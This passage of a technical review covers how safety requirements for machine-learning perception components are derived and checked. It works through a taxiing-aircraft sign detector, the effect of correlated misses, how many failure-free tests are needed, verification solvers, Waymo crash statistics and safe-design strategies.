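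Pai also corrects the earlier fault tree. Dmitriev and colleagues treated a missing alert as a loss of the alert function, but the network can miss a sign, and so give no alert, while all the equipment is working. Pai moves this case to the malfunction branch and keeps the earlier figures, so the correction doesn't change the limit.

### Six detections in twelve images

The aircraft taxis at up to 30 knots, or 15.4 metres per second, and the system has to detect a sign from up to 85 metres away. The pilot takes three seconds to react, and the brakes can decelerate the aircraft at 6 metres per second squared. At these figures, the aircraft covers 46 metres before the pilot reacts and another 20 while braking. That leaves about 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, to detect the sign. Dmitriev and colleagues derived a sequence length of 12 images from these and other system characteristics, which implies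 that the network processes about ten images a second.

The component confirms a sign if the network detects it in at least x of the n images, in any order. It therefore fails if the network misses the sign in at least y = n − x + 1 of them. If the network misses the sign in each image with probability p, and the misses are independent, the probability of failing to confirm it follows the binomial formula:

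P(sign not confirmed) = Σ C(n, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = y to i = n

C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the n images contain the misses. With 12 images and six required detections, y is 7. The result then reaches the limit of 2 in 10,000 when p is about 0.124. Pai sets the requirement a little lower, at 0.1.

By the same formula, requiring seven detections would reduce the permitted miss rate to about 0.08, and requiring five would raise it to about 0.17. With a lower threshold, a worse model can meet the target, but it also takes fewer mistaken detections to trigger a false alarm. Pai's calculation covers only scenes that contain a sign. Pai leaves false detections for later work and concedes that this makes the current requirements too optimistic. Dmitriev and colleagues had required five detections and permitted a miss rate of 0.19, using a different probability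 distribution. In the binomial formula, those values give a failure probability of about 4 in 10,000, twice the limit.

Pai's ten requirements include several that express the same limit in different ways. The main ones are these.

| What the requirement covers | Limit |
|---|---|
| Component fails to confirm a sign | Less than 2 in 10,000 |
| Detections needed to confirm a sign | At least 6 in 12 images |
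| Network misses the sign in an image | Probability of at most 0.1 |
| Share of images missed within a sequence | At most 0.187 |
| Expected error rate on new images (*generalisation error*) | At most 0.124 |
| Miss rate on the test images | At most 0.1, so recall of at least 0.9 |

The figure of 0.187 is the average number of misses in a sequence plus one standard deviation, with the sum divided by 12. It can't sensibly apply to every sequence, because three misses in 12 images would exceed it even though the component would still confirm the sign easily. A network with an independent 10 per cent chance of missing each image would miss three or more in about 11 per cent of sequences.

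For all these figures, Pai also assumes that the camera works and is properly mounted, that the images arrive uncorrupted and in order, and that the airport contains nothing the network could mistake for a No Entry sign.

### Misses in neighbouring images

The permitted miss rate is surprisingly high. Even if the limit were a hundred times stricter, at 2 in a million, the formula would still allow the network to miss the sign in about 6 per cent of images. The formula treats the 12 images as independent chances to see the sign, which makes seven misses very unlikely.

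Suppose the component needs six detections in 12 images to confirm a sign, and the network misses the sign in one image out of ten. The probability that the component fails to confirm the sign depends heavily on how correlated the misses are.

| How the misses occur | Probability of failing to confirm |
|---|---|
| Independently in each image | About 5 in 100,000 |
| Fully correlated: all 12 images or none | 1 in 10 |
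| Independently, except for 1 sign in 1,000 that the network misses in every image | About 1 in 1,000 |

The last row is the most worrying because a tester would hardly notice the problem. The few signs that the network always misses raise the miss rate per image only from 0.1 to about 0.101, but they put the component at five times its limit. If misses were fully correlated, the permitted miss rate per image would be 0.0002 instead of 0.124.

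Neighbouring images are correlated. At top taxiing speed and ten images a second, the aircraft moves about a metre and a half between images. If low sun or dirt hides the sign in one image, it will probably hide it in the next. The network has no memory of earlier images and its errors are systematic, so very similar images tend to produce the same error.

Pai acknowledges that the images aren't independent but argues that the requirements remain valid because they meet the safety limit by construction and only specify what the component must achieve. Pai says testers must then verify the component on realistic, correlated sequences, without using the binomial formula. This argument works for the first requirement, because testing whether the component confirms the sign on real sequences would expose the correlation. It doesn't work for the limit of 0.1 per image, which keeps the component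 within 2 in 10,000 only if the misses are independent or nearly so. Otherwise, a network could meet the limit while the component failed far too often. The requirement for each image can therefore guide training, but the safety claim has to rest on tests of whole sequences.

Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) met the same difficulty in *The missing link*, which relates crash rates to a detector's errors in single frames. In their example, a car drives towards a stopped car at up to 40 kilometres an hour. It uses lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, and processes ten frames a second. They found from physics and simulation that the shortest dangerous interruption of braking is 0.48 seconds, or five frames. The car's software keeps tracking an object until the detector has missed it in nine frames in a row. A crash therefore requires at least 14 misses, out of at most 55 frames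 during the approach.

They too use the binomial formula, but they distinguish between causes of error. Rain disturbs each frame in a different way, so they consider it reasonable to treat the errors it causes as independent. A car with an unusually reflective surface causes the same problem in every frame. They also expect that if a detector misses an unusual type of car once, it will probably keep missing it. They conclude that typical and unusual cars need separate formulas, but their example includes only the formula for typical cars.

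### Errors that matter for safety

Whether a derived number is meaningful also depends on the metric. Overall accuracy is the share of all images that a model gets right, whatever the consequences of its errors. If only one airport image in a hundred contained a No Entry sign, a network that never reported a sign would be 99 per cent accurate but miss every sign. Its recall on images with a sign would be zero. Pai's requirements use recall because the analysis covers only scenes that contain a sign, where every error is a miss.

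Recall can also mix errors with very different consequences. For the danger of hitting a stopped car, Salay and colleagues therefore count only failures to detect the vehicle directly ahead. Missing a parked car at the side of the road in the same frame does not affect this score. A different hazard, such as turning left across oncoming traffic, needs its own score. The drawback is that each score needs enough test images of its own.

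In the lidar example, the detector missed the car ahead in 5.2 per cent of 1,479 ordinary frames and 4.5 per cent of 67 frames from crowded scenes. To allow for chance, Salay and colleagues used the upper limits of 99 per cent confidence intervals, 6.7 and 11.0 per cent. With these rates, the binomial formula gives the probability that the detector would miss the car at least 14 times during an approach as about 1 in 100,000 in ordinary scenes and 2 in 1,000 in crowded ones. Weighted by how often each kind of scene occurs, the combined probability is about 1 in 10,000, and crowded scenes account for 89 per cent of it. The measured miss rate was no higher in crowded scenes, so their large share mostly reflects the shortage of crowded test frames.

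Salay and colleagues assume one stopped car every 500 metres, so a 1 in 10,000 chance of a crash at each one means a crash about every 125 hours of driving at 40 kilometres an hour. The estimate is deliberately pessimistic, because it puts a stopped car at every junction and assumes that every sequence with 14 misses ends in a crash, even though some would not. Still, this crash rate could not have been estimated from the detection rate of about 95 per cent alone.

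Dong, Huang and colleagues (2022) make a similar distinction in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*. Reading a red traffic light as green is dangerous, whereas reading green as red is mainly a performance problem. Their main metric, the probability that the model misclassifies a random input, is the same as Pai's failure probability. They say only safety-related errors should count towards it, but for simplicity they count both kinds in a worked example. Their distinction also depends on the situation, since a car that stops unexpectedly at a green light may cause a crash behind it.

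### Errors inherited from the hazard analysis

Pai starts from an existing fault tree. Dong and colleagues show how to build one, with a simulated underwater robot that inspects pipelines and power cables as their example. They begin with a hazard and operability study, in which specialists use guide words such as "too late", "no value" and "wrong value" to look for possible deviations in each data flow. For each deviation, they ask what could cause it and what would follow. For example, the object detector might misclassify an object and pass a wrong value to the path planner, and the robot might then collide with the pipeline. Possible remedies include acoustic guidance, a minimum reliability for recognising critical objects, and keeping a greater distance when detection is uncertain. A remedy can create new safety requirements, so the specialists repeat the study.

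The engineers then link each cause to its consequences in a chain of events, and each chain becomes a path through a fault tree. They can calculate the accident rate from the components' failure rates, or divide the tolerable accident rate among the components. In practice they try different failure rates for the components, retraining the model or improving other parts, until the accident rate is tolerable.

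For the underwater robot, however, Dong and colleagues had no tolerable rate to divide. They suggest using the record of human divers and remote operators as a benchmark, but found little data on it. They could estimate how often the network misclassified objects, but could not determine whether that rate was low enough.

Even with a target, the requirement on the model can be wrong if the hazard analysis is wrong. If an aircraft met ten No Entry signs per flight instead of two, the limit for each sign would be 4 in 100,000, and a miss rate of 0.1 would be too high even if misses were independent. The rating of minor also assumes that pilots look for the signs themselves. If crews came to rely on the alert and looked less carefully, a missed sign could have much worse effects, and the rating and every limit derived from it would be wrong. Testing the network would not reveal either mistake,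 because both concern how people use the aircraft.

The analysis can also miss a hazard altogether, partly because learned components fail in ways that conventional equipment doesn't. In a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, Paul, Prince and colleagues use safety assessments at several levels to look for such failure conditions in an AI-assisted system for aligning aircraft with a runway.

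Salay and colleagues reserve part of the crash budget for situations that nobody has listed. They suggest basing its size on an American catalogue of situations that precede crashes, which covers 99.4 per cent of reported crashes involving light vehicles. The remaining 0.6 per cent would be a starting point if automated cars crashed in the same situations as human drivers, which is doubtful because an automated car might fail to see a lorry that any driver would notice. In the lidar example, which covers a single hazard, they do not assign a value to this part of the budget.

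## What tests and proofs can demonstrate

Under Pai's limit, the taxiing aircraft's component must miss fewer than 2 in 10,000 No Entry signs. The most direct way to show this is to run the component on recorded approaches to signs and count the misses. Testers then have to decide how many approaches are enough.

### Counting tests without a failure

Suppose a component fails each test with probability p, and the tests are independent. It passes one test with probability 1 − p and n tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers choose n so that a component exactly at the limit would rarely pass them all. For a confidence level C, such as 95 per cent, its chance of passing must be at most 1 − C:

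(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 1 − C

Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − p), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives

n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

| Limit on the failure probability | Confidence | Tests needed, all without a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 2 in 10,000 | 95% | About 15,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95% | About 30,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.99% | About 92,100 |
| 1 in a billion | 99% | About 4.6 billion |

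Showing with 95 per cent confidence that the probability of failure is below a limit p takes roughly 3/p tests with no failures, so a limit ten times stricter takes ten times as many tests. Raising the confidence from 95 to 99.99 per cent only triples the number of tests.

An airline could film 15,000 approaches, which would take about 7,500 flights at two signs per flight. But aviation's limit for critical functions such as flight control is a one-in-a-billion chance of failure per hour of operation, according to *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026). Testing for a rate that low would take 4.6 billion tests, or 146 years at one test per second.

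The 95 per cent figure means that a component worse than the limit would pass such a test at most 5 per cent of the time. It doesn't mean that this component has a 95 per cent chance of meeting the limit. A good component can also fail the test. If the limit is 1 failure in 10,000, a component that fails a tenth as often as the limit allows still has a 26 per cent chance of at least one failure in 30,000 tests.

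If testers see one failure, they have to use the probability of at most one failure instead:

(1 − p)ⁿ + n · p · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 1 − C

| Failures seen | Upper limit on p after 30,000 tests, at 95% | Tests needed to show 1 in 10,000, at 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 1.6 in 10,000 | 47,400 |
| 2 | 2.1 in 10,000 | 63,000 |
| 3 | 2.6 in 10,000 | 77,500 |

A single failure therefore doesn't prove that the component is over its limit, but it raises the upper bound on the failure rate by about 60 per cent. Testers also can't respond by simply running 17,400 more tests, because that gives the component a second chance to pass. A component exactly at the limit would then pass about 7.6 per cent of the time instead of 5. Testers have to decide when to stop testing before they begin.

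### When the test conditions don't hold

The formula works only if the tests represent the inputs the component will receive in use. Suppose one approach in a thousand takes place in fog, where the component misses half the signs, and the recordings contain no fog. The component could pass 30,000 tests while fog alone gave it a failure probability of 5 in 10,000. Dong and colleagues point out that developers often collect balanced data on purpose, so that the model does well on every category. The error rate on such a set differs from the error rate in use, but testers who know how often each category occurs in use can reweight the results.

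Images that are nearly the same are not independent tests. Thirty thousand images of signs might come from only 2,500 approaches of 12 images each. If the network tends to get a whole approach right or wrong, the testers effectively have 2,500 tests, and the upper limit is 12 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 10,000. The limit is even higher if the same few airports supply all the approaches.

Labels can be wrong in two ways. If the people who label the images overlook a pedestrian in a dark coat and the detector misses the same pedestrian, the test records a success. If they mark a pedestrian who isn't there, the test records a false failure. With one mistake of the second kind in every 1,000 images, 30,000 tests would contain about 30 false failures, far too many to show that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000. Sometimes there is no right label. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) note in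 *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* that two people may label the same image differently, which leaves an error that training cannot remove.

Test data must also have had no influence on training. Dong and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, and it got 1.9 per cent of the training images wrong but 8.5 per cent of the test images. Repeated testing can make a test set unreliable even if developers never train on it. If they test 20 versions of a model that are all exactly at the limit, and each has a 5 per cent chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 64 per cent, assuming the versions pass or fail independently.

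Finally, the result applies only to the model that was tested. After retraining, the developers strictly need another 30,000 tests. They can reuse the recordings only if nobody used the earlier failures to guide the retraining, but developers usually retrain to fix such failures.

### What prior evidence can add

The formula leaves out everything the assessors knew before testing, such as the results of reviews or the record of a similar product. Bayesian methods include this knowledge. The assessor expresses it as a probability distribution over possible values of p, called the prior, and updates the distribution as test results come in. But nobody knows enough to justify a complete prior, and the prior's exact shape can strongly affect the result.

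*Conservative Bayesian inference* asks the assessor for much less, perhaps one statement, and then uses the most pessimistic prior that is consistent with it. Suppose the testers want to show a limit p of 1 in 10,000. Before testing, the assessor is 90 per cent sure that the failure probability is no more than a stricter value ε of 1 in 100,000. The most pessimistic prior then places 90 per cent of the probability exactly at ε. It places the other 10 per cent just above p, where a bad component is hardest to detect. With θ standing for the initial 90 per cent, the confidence in the limit after n tests without a failure is

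θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

This reaches 95 per cent after about 8,300 tests, compared with 30,000 from the plain formula. If the assessor starts out only 50 per cent sure, it takes about 32,700 tests, so weak prior evidence does not reduce the number of tests needed. The two 95 per cent figures also mean different things, because only the Bayesian one is a degree of belief about this component. If the assessor starts out 90 per cent sure that the component meets the limit, but is not sure of anything stricter, no number of successful tests raises the confidence above 90 per cent, because a component just over the limit passes almost as often as one just under it.

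So a great deal depends on where the 90 per cent comes from. Dong and colleagues list several Bayesian models for conventional software, including one by Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) for the case where testers have seen no failures, but consider the prior knowledge such models need quite hard to gather for a learned component. Some of the models use a probability that the program is perfect. Perfection is at least conceivable for a short program with a complete specification, but Bensalem and colleagues doubt that this approach can work for a trained model, because its failures are too easy to find.

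### Weighting local robustness by use

Dong and colleagues propose getting more information out of each test image by also checking many slightly altered versions of it. A model is *robust* around an image if small changes to the image don't alter the model's answer. Robustness alone is weak evidence of safety, since a classifier that answers "dog" to everything is perfectly robust. Dong and colleagues therefore count an answer as a success only if it is correct. They also weight each region of inputs by how often such inputs occur in use. They call this distribution of inputs the *operational profile*, which is the same as Pai's P(x).

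Their method has four steps:

1. Divide the possible inputs into cells so small that all inputs in a cell should have the same correct label.
2. Estimate from operating data the probability Opᵢ that the next input falls in cell i.
3. Estimate the error rate λᵢ in each cell by sampling inputs from it at random.
4. Combine the cells into an overall failure probability, λ = Σ Opᵢ · λᵢ, and combine the uncertainties in the same way.

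In one demonstration on an artificial problem, a model had to sort points in a square into two classes. The unweighted average error rate over 62,500 cells of the square was 0.30 per cent. Weighting the cells by how common their inputs were raised the estimate to 0.49 per cent, because the model made most of its mistakes near the boundary between the classes, where inputs were also most common.

The test error in the same example was 1.8 per cent, almost four times the weighted estimate. If the test points follow the operational profile, both figures estimate the same quantity, so the gap is troubling. Dong and colleagues take it as a sign that the model is robust. It may also come from how they handle cells without labelled data. They take the model's most frequent prediction in the cell as the correct label, so a cell where the model is consistently wrong looks almost free of errors. Results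 from their other artificial datasets fit this explanation. With sparse data, the test error was 8.0 per cent and the estimate 0.83 per cent. With dense data, the two were much closer, at 0.79 and 0.52 per cent.

The upper limits also look too tight. For the first example, the published limit at 97.5 per cent confidence is 0.4899 per cent, barely above the estimate of 0.4891 per cent. The same table gives a variance of 0.000004, and using that in the paper's formula gives a limit of about 0.9 per cent. The published limit makes sense only if 0.000004 is the standard deviation.

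Images need further shortcuts, because the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of pixels. Dong and colleagues compress each image into 8 or 16 numbers, estimate the operational profile from those, and check a random sample of cells. They list seven assumptions, including that the estimates for different cells are independent, which they admit is hard to justify in practice.

The method seems more useful for comparing models than for certifying one. In a test with a small wheeled robot that recognises traffic signs, Dong and colleagues trained a second model on deliberately altered images to make it more robust. Average precision, a standard score for detectors, fell from 0.98 to about 0.81, which a robustness score alone would not have shown. They warn that so large a loss can cancel the gain in robustness.

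### Driverless mileage

Driving on public roads tests cars under the real operational profile, and crashes don't have to be labelled by hand. In 2016, Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied the failure-free formula to road deaths. American traffic then caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95 per cent confidence that automated cars have no higher a death rate, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

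By June 2026, the robotaxi company Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The newest peer-reviewed comparison with human drivers appears to be the company's own, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025). It covers the first 56.7 million miles and takes the human crash rates from police reports and state mileage data. Waymo summarises the result as 79 per cent fewer injury crashes, according to Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026). eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out* gives a reduction of 85 per cent for suspected serious injuries.

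Waymo has since extended the comparison to all 271.3 million miles, using the same methods. The intervals below are calculated from its crash counts, assuming the human rates are exact.

| Outcome | Waymo, crashes per million miles | Human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77–85% |
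| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85–99% |

The human rates cover passenger vehicles in the same cities, excluding freeway driving, and give more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most. Waymo also raises the human rate for injury crashes, because American drivers don't report about 32 per cent of them to the police. Without this adjustment, the reduction would still be about 74 per cent. Waymo can't adjust for the time of day, and its cities have hardly any snow, so the figures don't measure safety in snow.

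The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, independently compared the crash rates of automated cars and human drivers. For the preprint *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read descriptions of 736 crashes involving automated cars from several companies. They judged that a reasonable person would definitely or possibly have reported 22 per cent of them to the police. Carrier Management (2026) reports that 64 of these reportable crashes involved driverless Waymo cars, in about 50 million miles. That rate is 68 per cent lower than the rate for human drivers. Chance alone could put the reduction anywhere between roughly 59 and 75 per cent, and other readers might have counted more or fewer than 64 crashes. Waymo's cars ran into the back of other vehicles 91 per cent less often than human drivers did, and were hit from behind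 40 per cent less often.

Insurance claims support the same conclusion. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles that found 88 per cent fewer property damage claims and 92 per cent fewer injury claims than for human drivers. Compared with human drivers in the latest cars, the reductions were still 86 and 90 per cent. According to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026), other companies' safety is much harder to judge because Waymo is the only major robotaxi operator that publishes its driverless mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types across all companies, which doesn't require mileage data but can't show how often any company's vehicles crash.

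The evidence is strong for injuries but not for deaths. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crash in the federal reports for July 2021 to December 2024. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, ordinary drivers would average only about half a death in 50 million miles, so zero deaths would be unsurprising for them too. Waymo's larger dataset doesn't resolve this, because it counts deaths together with serious injuries. Its figures imply three such crashes in 271.3 million miles, where human drivers would have had about 58. If none of the three was fatal, the upper limit at 95 per cent confidence would be about 1.1 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, roughly the national death rate. If one was fatal, the limit would be about 1.7. The comparison is rough because the national rate includes rural roads and freeways.

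Fleet evidence has other drawbacks for someone assessing a component. It describes the whole car, with all its sensors, on selected streets, so a low crash rate doesn't show that the camera's error rate is low. It also becomes available only after release, when the public has already been exposed to the risk. Waymo says it decides before release, in a safety case, whether a software version is safe enough, and later uses the crash figures to check that decision. With each new version, it is also unclear how far miles driven on earlier versions still count as evidence.

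### RoMA, gRoMA and one in a billion

Some researchers try to avoid huge numbers of tests by fitting a curve to the model's confidence scores. Levy and Perl describe one such method, Robustness Measurement and Assessment (RoMA). It starts with a single input, such as an image of a pedestrian, and makes many random changes to it, each below a chosen size. For each changed input, RoMA records the highest confidence score the network gives to any wrong answer. A statistical test, usually Anderson–Darling, then checks whether these scores follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. If they don't, RoMA applies a Box–Cox transformation and tests them again. Once the scores fit, RoMA uses their mean and standard deviation to calculate how likely a wrong answer's score is to cross a chosen threshold.

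If the highest wrong score averages 0.20 over 1,000 altered images, with a standard deviation of 0.05, a threshold of 0.50 is six standard deviations above the mean. A normally distributed score exceeds that level about once in a billion times, so RoMA would report a failure probability of one in a billion, even though none of the 1,000 samples failed. That result depends on the far end of the distribution, which 1,000 samples can't check. If a weak spot in the network made it fail on one altered image in 100,000, the samples would probably miss it and the normal distribution would still fit.

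gRoMA extends the method from one input to a whole category. It draws a random set of pedestrian images, runs RoMA on each one that the network classifies correctly, and averages the results. A standard formula, Hoeffding's inequality, then limits how far this average is likely to be from the average over all such images. Leaving out the misclassified images is a serious limitation for a safety claim. A detector that missed one pedestrian in 20 could still get an excellent score, because gRoMA would examine only the other 19.

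Levy and Perl compare RoMA's probability estimates with exact results on small networks of about 300 units from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. The exact method divides the input space into smaller and smaller regions until the network's answer in each is known. RoMA's estimates took under 16 minutes and differed from the exact probabilities by less than 1 per cent. The exact method took hours, and it timed out after 24 hours on slightly larger problems.

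This is good evidence that RoMA can measure failure rates of a few per cent, but no evidence that it can measure rates of one in a billion. If the permitted error of 1 per cent means one percentage point, as it seems to, it is ten million times larger than a one-in-a-billion rate.

The scores also don't always follow a normal distribution. When researchers added random typing errors to the input of language models, the scores often failed the normality test even after the transformation. The estimates were still close, at 94.44 per cent against a true value of 94.61 in one case. But Levy and Perl accept that without normality the method gives no formal guarantee. They suggest narrowing the range of changes until the scores fit a normal distribution or, where feasible, counting every case exactly.

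They also propose using these tools to certify an automatic emergency brake to one failure in a billion at 99 per cent confidence, as part of a wider proposal for regulators. Hoeffding's inequality is meant to supply the number of samples. For a margin of error t and a permitted chance α of being wrong, it requires

n ≥ ln(1/α) / (2t²)

With t at one in a billion and α at 0.01, n is about 2.3 × 10¹⁸. A computer that checked a billion images every second would need 73 years. The failure-free formula requires 4.6 billion tests to support the same claim, 500 million times fewer. Hoeffding's inequality requires so many more because it has to hold for any failure rate, including one near a half, where results vary most. It doesn't take into account that results vary very little when failures are rare. Levy and Perl concede that the inequality is very conservative, but they don't work out n for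 this case.

Even that many samples would help only if the measured failure rate was zero, because a single failure would take the total above the limit. The units also differ, since Levy and Perl take the figure of one in a billion per hour from aviation, while the sampling gives a probability per image. A camera that records ten images a second takes 36,000 in an hour. The inequality is usable for ordinary targets. With 10,000 images, it gives a margin of about 1.5 percentage points at 99 per cent confidence.

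### What a solver can prove

A proof can cover infinitely many inputs without testing any of them. The best-known example is again ACAS Xu. Its networks take a few numbers describing the encounter, such as the distance to the other aircraft, its direction and the two speeds, and either advise a turn or report no conflict. Katz, Barrett and colleagues used a solver called Reluplex to prove properties of these networks. One property was that the network never reports no conflict when the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, within stated ranges of distance and speed.

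The solver looks for a counterexample, an input in the stated region that leads to the forbidden output. If it shows that none exists, it has proved the property. This is possible because each unit in such a network adds up its weighted inputs and returns the total if that is positive, and zero otherwise. In each case its output is a linear function of its inputs, which is easy to analyse.

Here is an invented network with two units that decides from the distance d to an obstacle, in metres, whether a car should brake:

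score = max(0, 8 − d) − max(0, 2d − 6)

The car brakes if the score is above zero, and the engineers want to prove that it brakes at every distance from 0 to 5 metres. In this range 8 − d is always positive, so the solver has to consider only one case for that unit. The other unit returns zero up to 3 metres, where the score is 8 − d and is at least 5. Beyond 3 metres the score is 14 − 3d, which falls to −1 at 5 metres. The solver returns 5 metres as a counterexample, which gives the engineers an exact distance at which the network fails. If they had checked only distances from 0 to 4 metres, the lowest score would have been 2 and the solver would have proved the property.

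The number of combinations of cases can reach four for two units and 2³⁰⁰, a 91-digit number, for 300 units. Solvers avoid checking most of these by showing, as with 8 − d, that many units can't switch within the region. But the problem is NP-complete, so no known method stays fast on every network as networks grow. Levy and Perl put the practical limit at a few thousand units.

Other methods calculate a range for each unit instead of considering every case. If the calculated range excludes the forbidden output, the property holds. Otherwise, the network may still be safe, because the calculation can combine extreme values that never occur together. Bensalem and colleagues say these methods can handle up to about 10,000 hidden units. Entrants in VNN-COMP, a yearly competition for verification tools, have since proved properties of image networks with millions of parameters, although typically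 only for very small changes to individual images.

The main obstacle to proving that a pedestrian detector is safe is probably the lack of a complete specification, rather than the detector's size. Engineers can write "straight ahead and approaching" as ranges of numbers for ACAS Xu because its inputs are distances, angles and speeds. For a pedestrian detector, they have to prove something weaker, for example that changing the brightness of each pixel by up to 2 per cent can't make the detector lose the pedestrian in one particular image. That proof doesn't cover the same pedestrian a step further to the left, because moving a person changes many pixels by much more than 2 per cent.

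A proof also covers only the property as written. If the engineers chose the wrong range of speeds for the approaching aircraft, the proof is still correct but doesn't apply to the encounters that matter. Proofs usually treat the network's arithmetic as exact, whereas the computer on board rounds its numbers. Bensalem and colleagues mention this rounding as a known problem with some solvers. They consider it infeasible in practice to guarantee absolutely that a learned component will never fail, because nobody can specify everything in its surroundings.

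Proofs can reduce the amount of testing. Dong and colleagues suggest using proofs instead of random sampling within a cell in their reliability model. If a solver proves that the model is right in 80 per cent of a cell, and inputs are spread evenly over the cell, engineers can count the other 20 per cent as errors and use that figure as an upper bound on the cell's error rate. They still need to know the correct label for the cell and how often the component will receive such inputs, and a solver can't determine either of these.

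## Removing and containing risk by design

Engineers use tests and proofs to find out how often a component fails. To make its failures rarer or less harmful, they have to change the component, the system around it, or the way people use it.

Möller and Hansson collected four safety strategies from conventional engineering, and Varshney and Alemzadeh worked out what each could mean for a learned component. *Inherently safe design* removes a hazard instead of controlling it. For example, filling an airship with a gas that can't burn removes the hazard of ignition, whereas equipment that prevents hydrogen from igniting only controls it and can fail. *Safety reserves* are the factors and margins that designers leave for the remaining risk. *Safe fail* means a system stays safe when it stops working as intended, like a train that brakes if the driver lets go of the control. *Procedural safeguards*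 are measures outside the core design, such as audits, training and posted warnings.

For a learned component, inherently safe design can mean choosing a model that people can interpret, and safe fail can mean letting the model return no answer. Procedural safeguards include software that warns inexperienced users about mistakes in setting up the training data, and publishing the data so outsiders can check them. Varshney and Alemzadeh also include simulated emergencies among these safeguards. For example, the developers of a surgical robot can simulate noisy sensors or wrong commands from a novice to learn when the team should switch to operating without the robot.

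Mohseni and colleagues sorted about 300 papers into three groups: inherently safe models, better performance and robustness, and run-time error detection. Methods in the second group, such as larger networks or more varied training data, make the model err less often. The survey deliberately covers only the model, but changes to the rest of the system may reduce the risk more than a better model would.

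Measures are generally strongest when they work even if nobody notices the model's mistake, and weakest when they depend on a person noticing it and reacting in time.

### Using the model less, or not at all

The surest protection against a learned component's errors is to use conventional software instead. Salay and Czarnecki propose reserving machine learning for functions that nobody can specify completely, which would leave the rest to conventional software. But conventional software is not a realistic alternative for recognising pedestrians, so designers more often restrict where and how they use the model.

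Restricting the operating domain changes the mix of inputs. In the earlier example with five possible images, the model failed with probability 0.31 on the country route, and 0.30 of that came from people in dark clothes on unlit roads. If the car stays off unlit roads at night, those images disappear. The remaining images had a total probability of 0.70, and the failures among them 0.01, so the same model now fails with probability 0.01/0.70, or about 0.014, which is about 20 times less often.

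Engineers can decide which conditions to exclude by working backwards from a hazard. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) does this for a car that parks itself. It lists what the car must be able to do, such as detect an obstacle, and what each ability depends on, such as light and weather. It then traces the events that could lead to a collision with a hidden pedestrian, arranges them in a fault tree, and links the events at the bottom to conditions sensors can measure. For example, it grades fog by visibility, from more than 1,610 metres to less than 60, and classes rain as heavy from 0.77 centimetres an hour.

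Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance also refine these limits automatically by fitting a decision tree to simulated drives. An engineer should check the results, because one published rule puts speeds above 44 kilometres an hour outside the domain, while another, for the same light, visibility and sun angle, allows speeds above 57 in rain of up to 1.84 centimetres an hour. That rainfall is more than twice the threshold for heavy rain.

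A restriction protects people only if the car stays within it. A car can use a satellite receiver to stay on approved roads, but it may need another learned model to recognise fog. According to the US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), such a detector will also make errors. If the developers make it sensitive enough to catch nearly every departure from the permitted conditions, it will also stop some cars in good conditions.

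Lowering a car's speed gives its detector more time. Suppose a camera can recognise a pedestrian 40 metres away, and the brakes slow the car at 6 metres per second squared. At 50 kilometres an hour the car needs 16 metres to stop, which leaves 24 metres, or 1.7 seconds, to detect the person. At 30 kilometres an hour it needs 6 metres to stop, which leaves 4.1 seconds for detection.

Designers can also limit the component's authority, meaning what the system may do based on its output alone. The alert in the taxiing aircraft only warns the pilots, so a false alert can't stop the aircraft on a taxiway. The drawback is that the system relies on the pilots to respond when an alert is correct.

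### Models that people can read

Varshney and Alemzadeh write that developers can make machine learning inherently safer by choosing a model whose decision rule people can read and by leaving out inputs that don't cause the outcome. They used readable rules to predict which IBM employees would resign within six months. When the team read the rules, they found that some relied on contracts that obliged staff from an acquired company to stay for a fixed time. That pattern fitted the old data but would not hold in future.

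They argue that explaining a deep network's output afterwards doesn't give the same protection, because the explanation isn't the rule the network uses. They accept that a readable model may score worse on standard tests.

This strategy suits tables of facts about employees or patients better than photographs, because a single pixel has no meaning that a reviewer could assess. Varshney and Alemzadeh knew of no self-driving car that was inherently safe in this sense. Developers of image models can at least look for false clues. The National Academies describe a model that distinguished bears from dogs largely by the snow in the background. Testers can expose this kind of error by changing the background and checking whether the model's answer changes.

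### A second channel

If designers can't avoid using a model they can't interpret, they can add a second channel that does the same job in a different way. Suppose a camera and a radar each miss 1 pedestrian in 100, and the car brakes if either detects one. If the misses are independent, both sensors miss only 1 pedestrian in 10,000. The car also brakes for either sensor's false detections, so it may brake unnecessarily almost twice as often.

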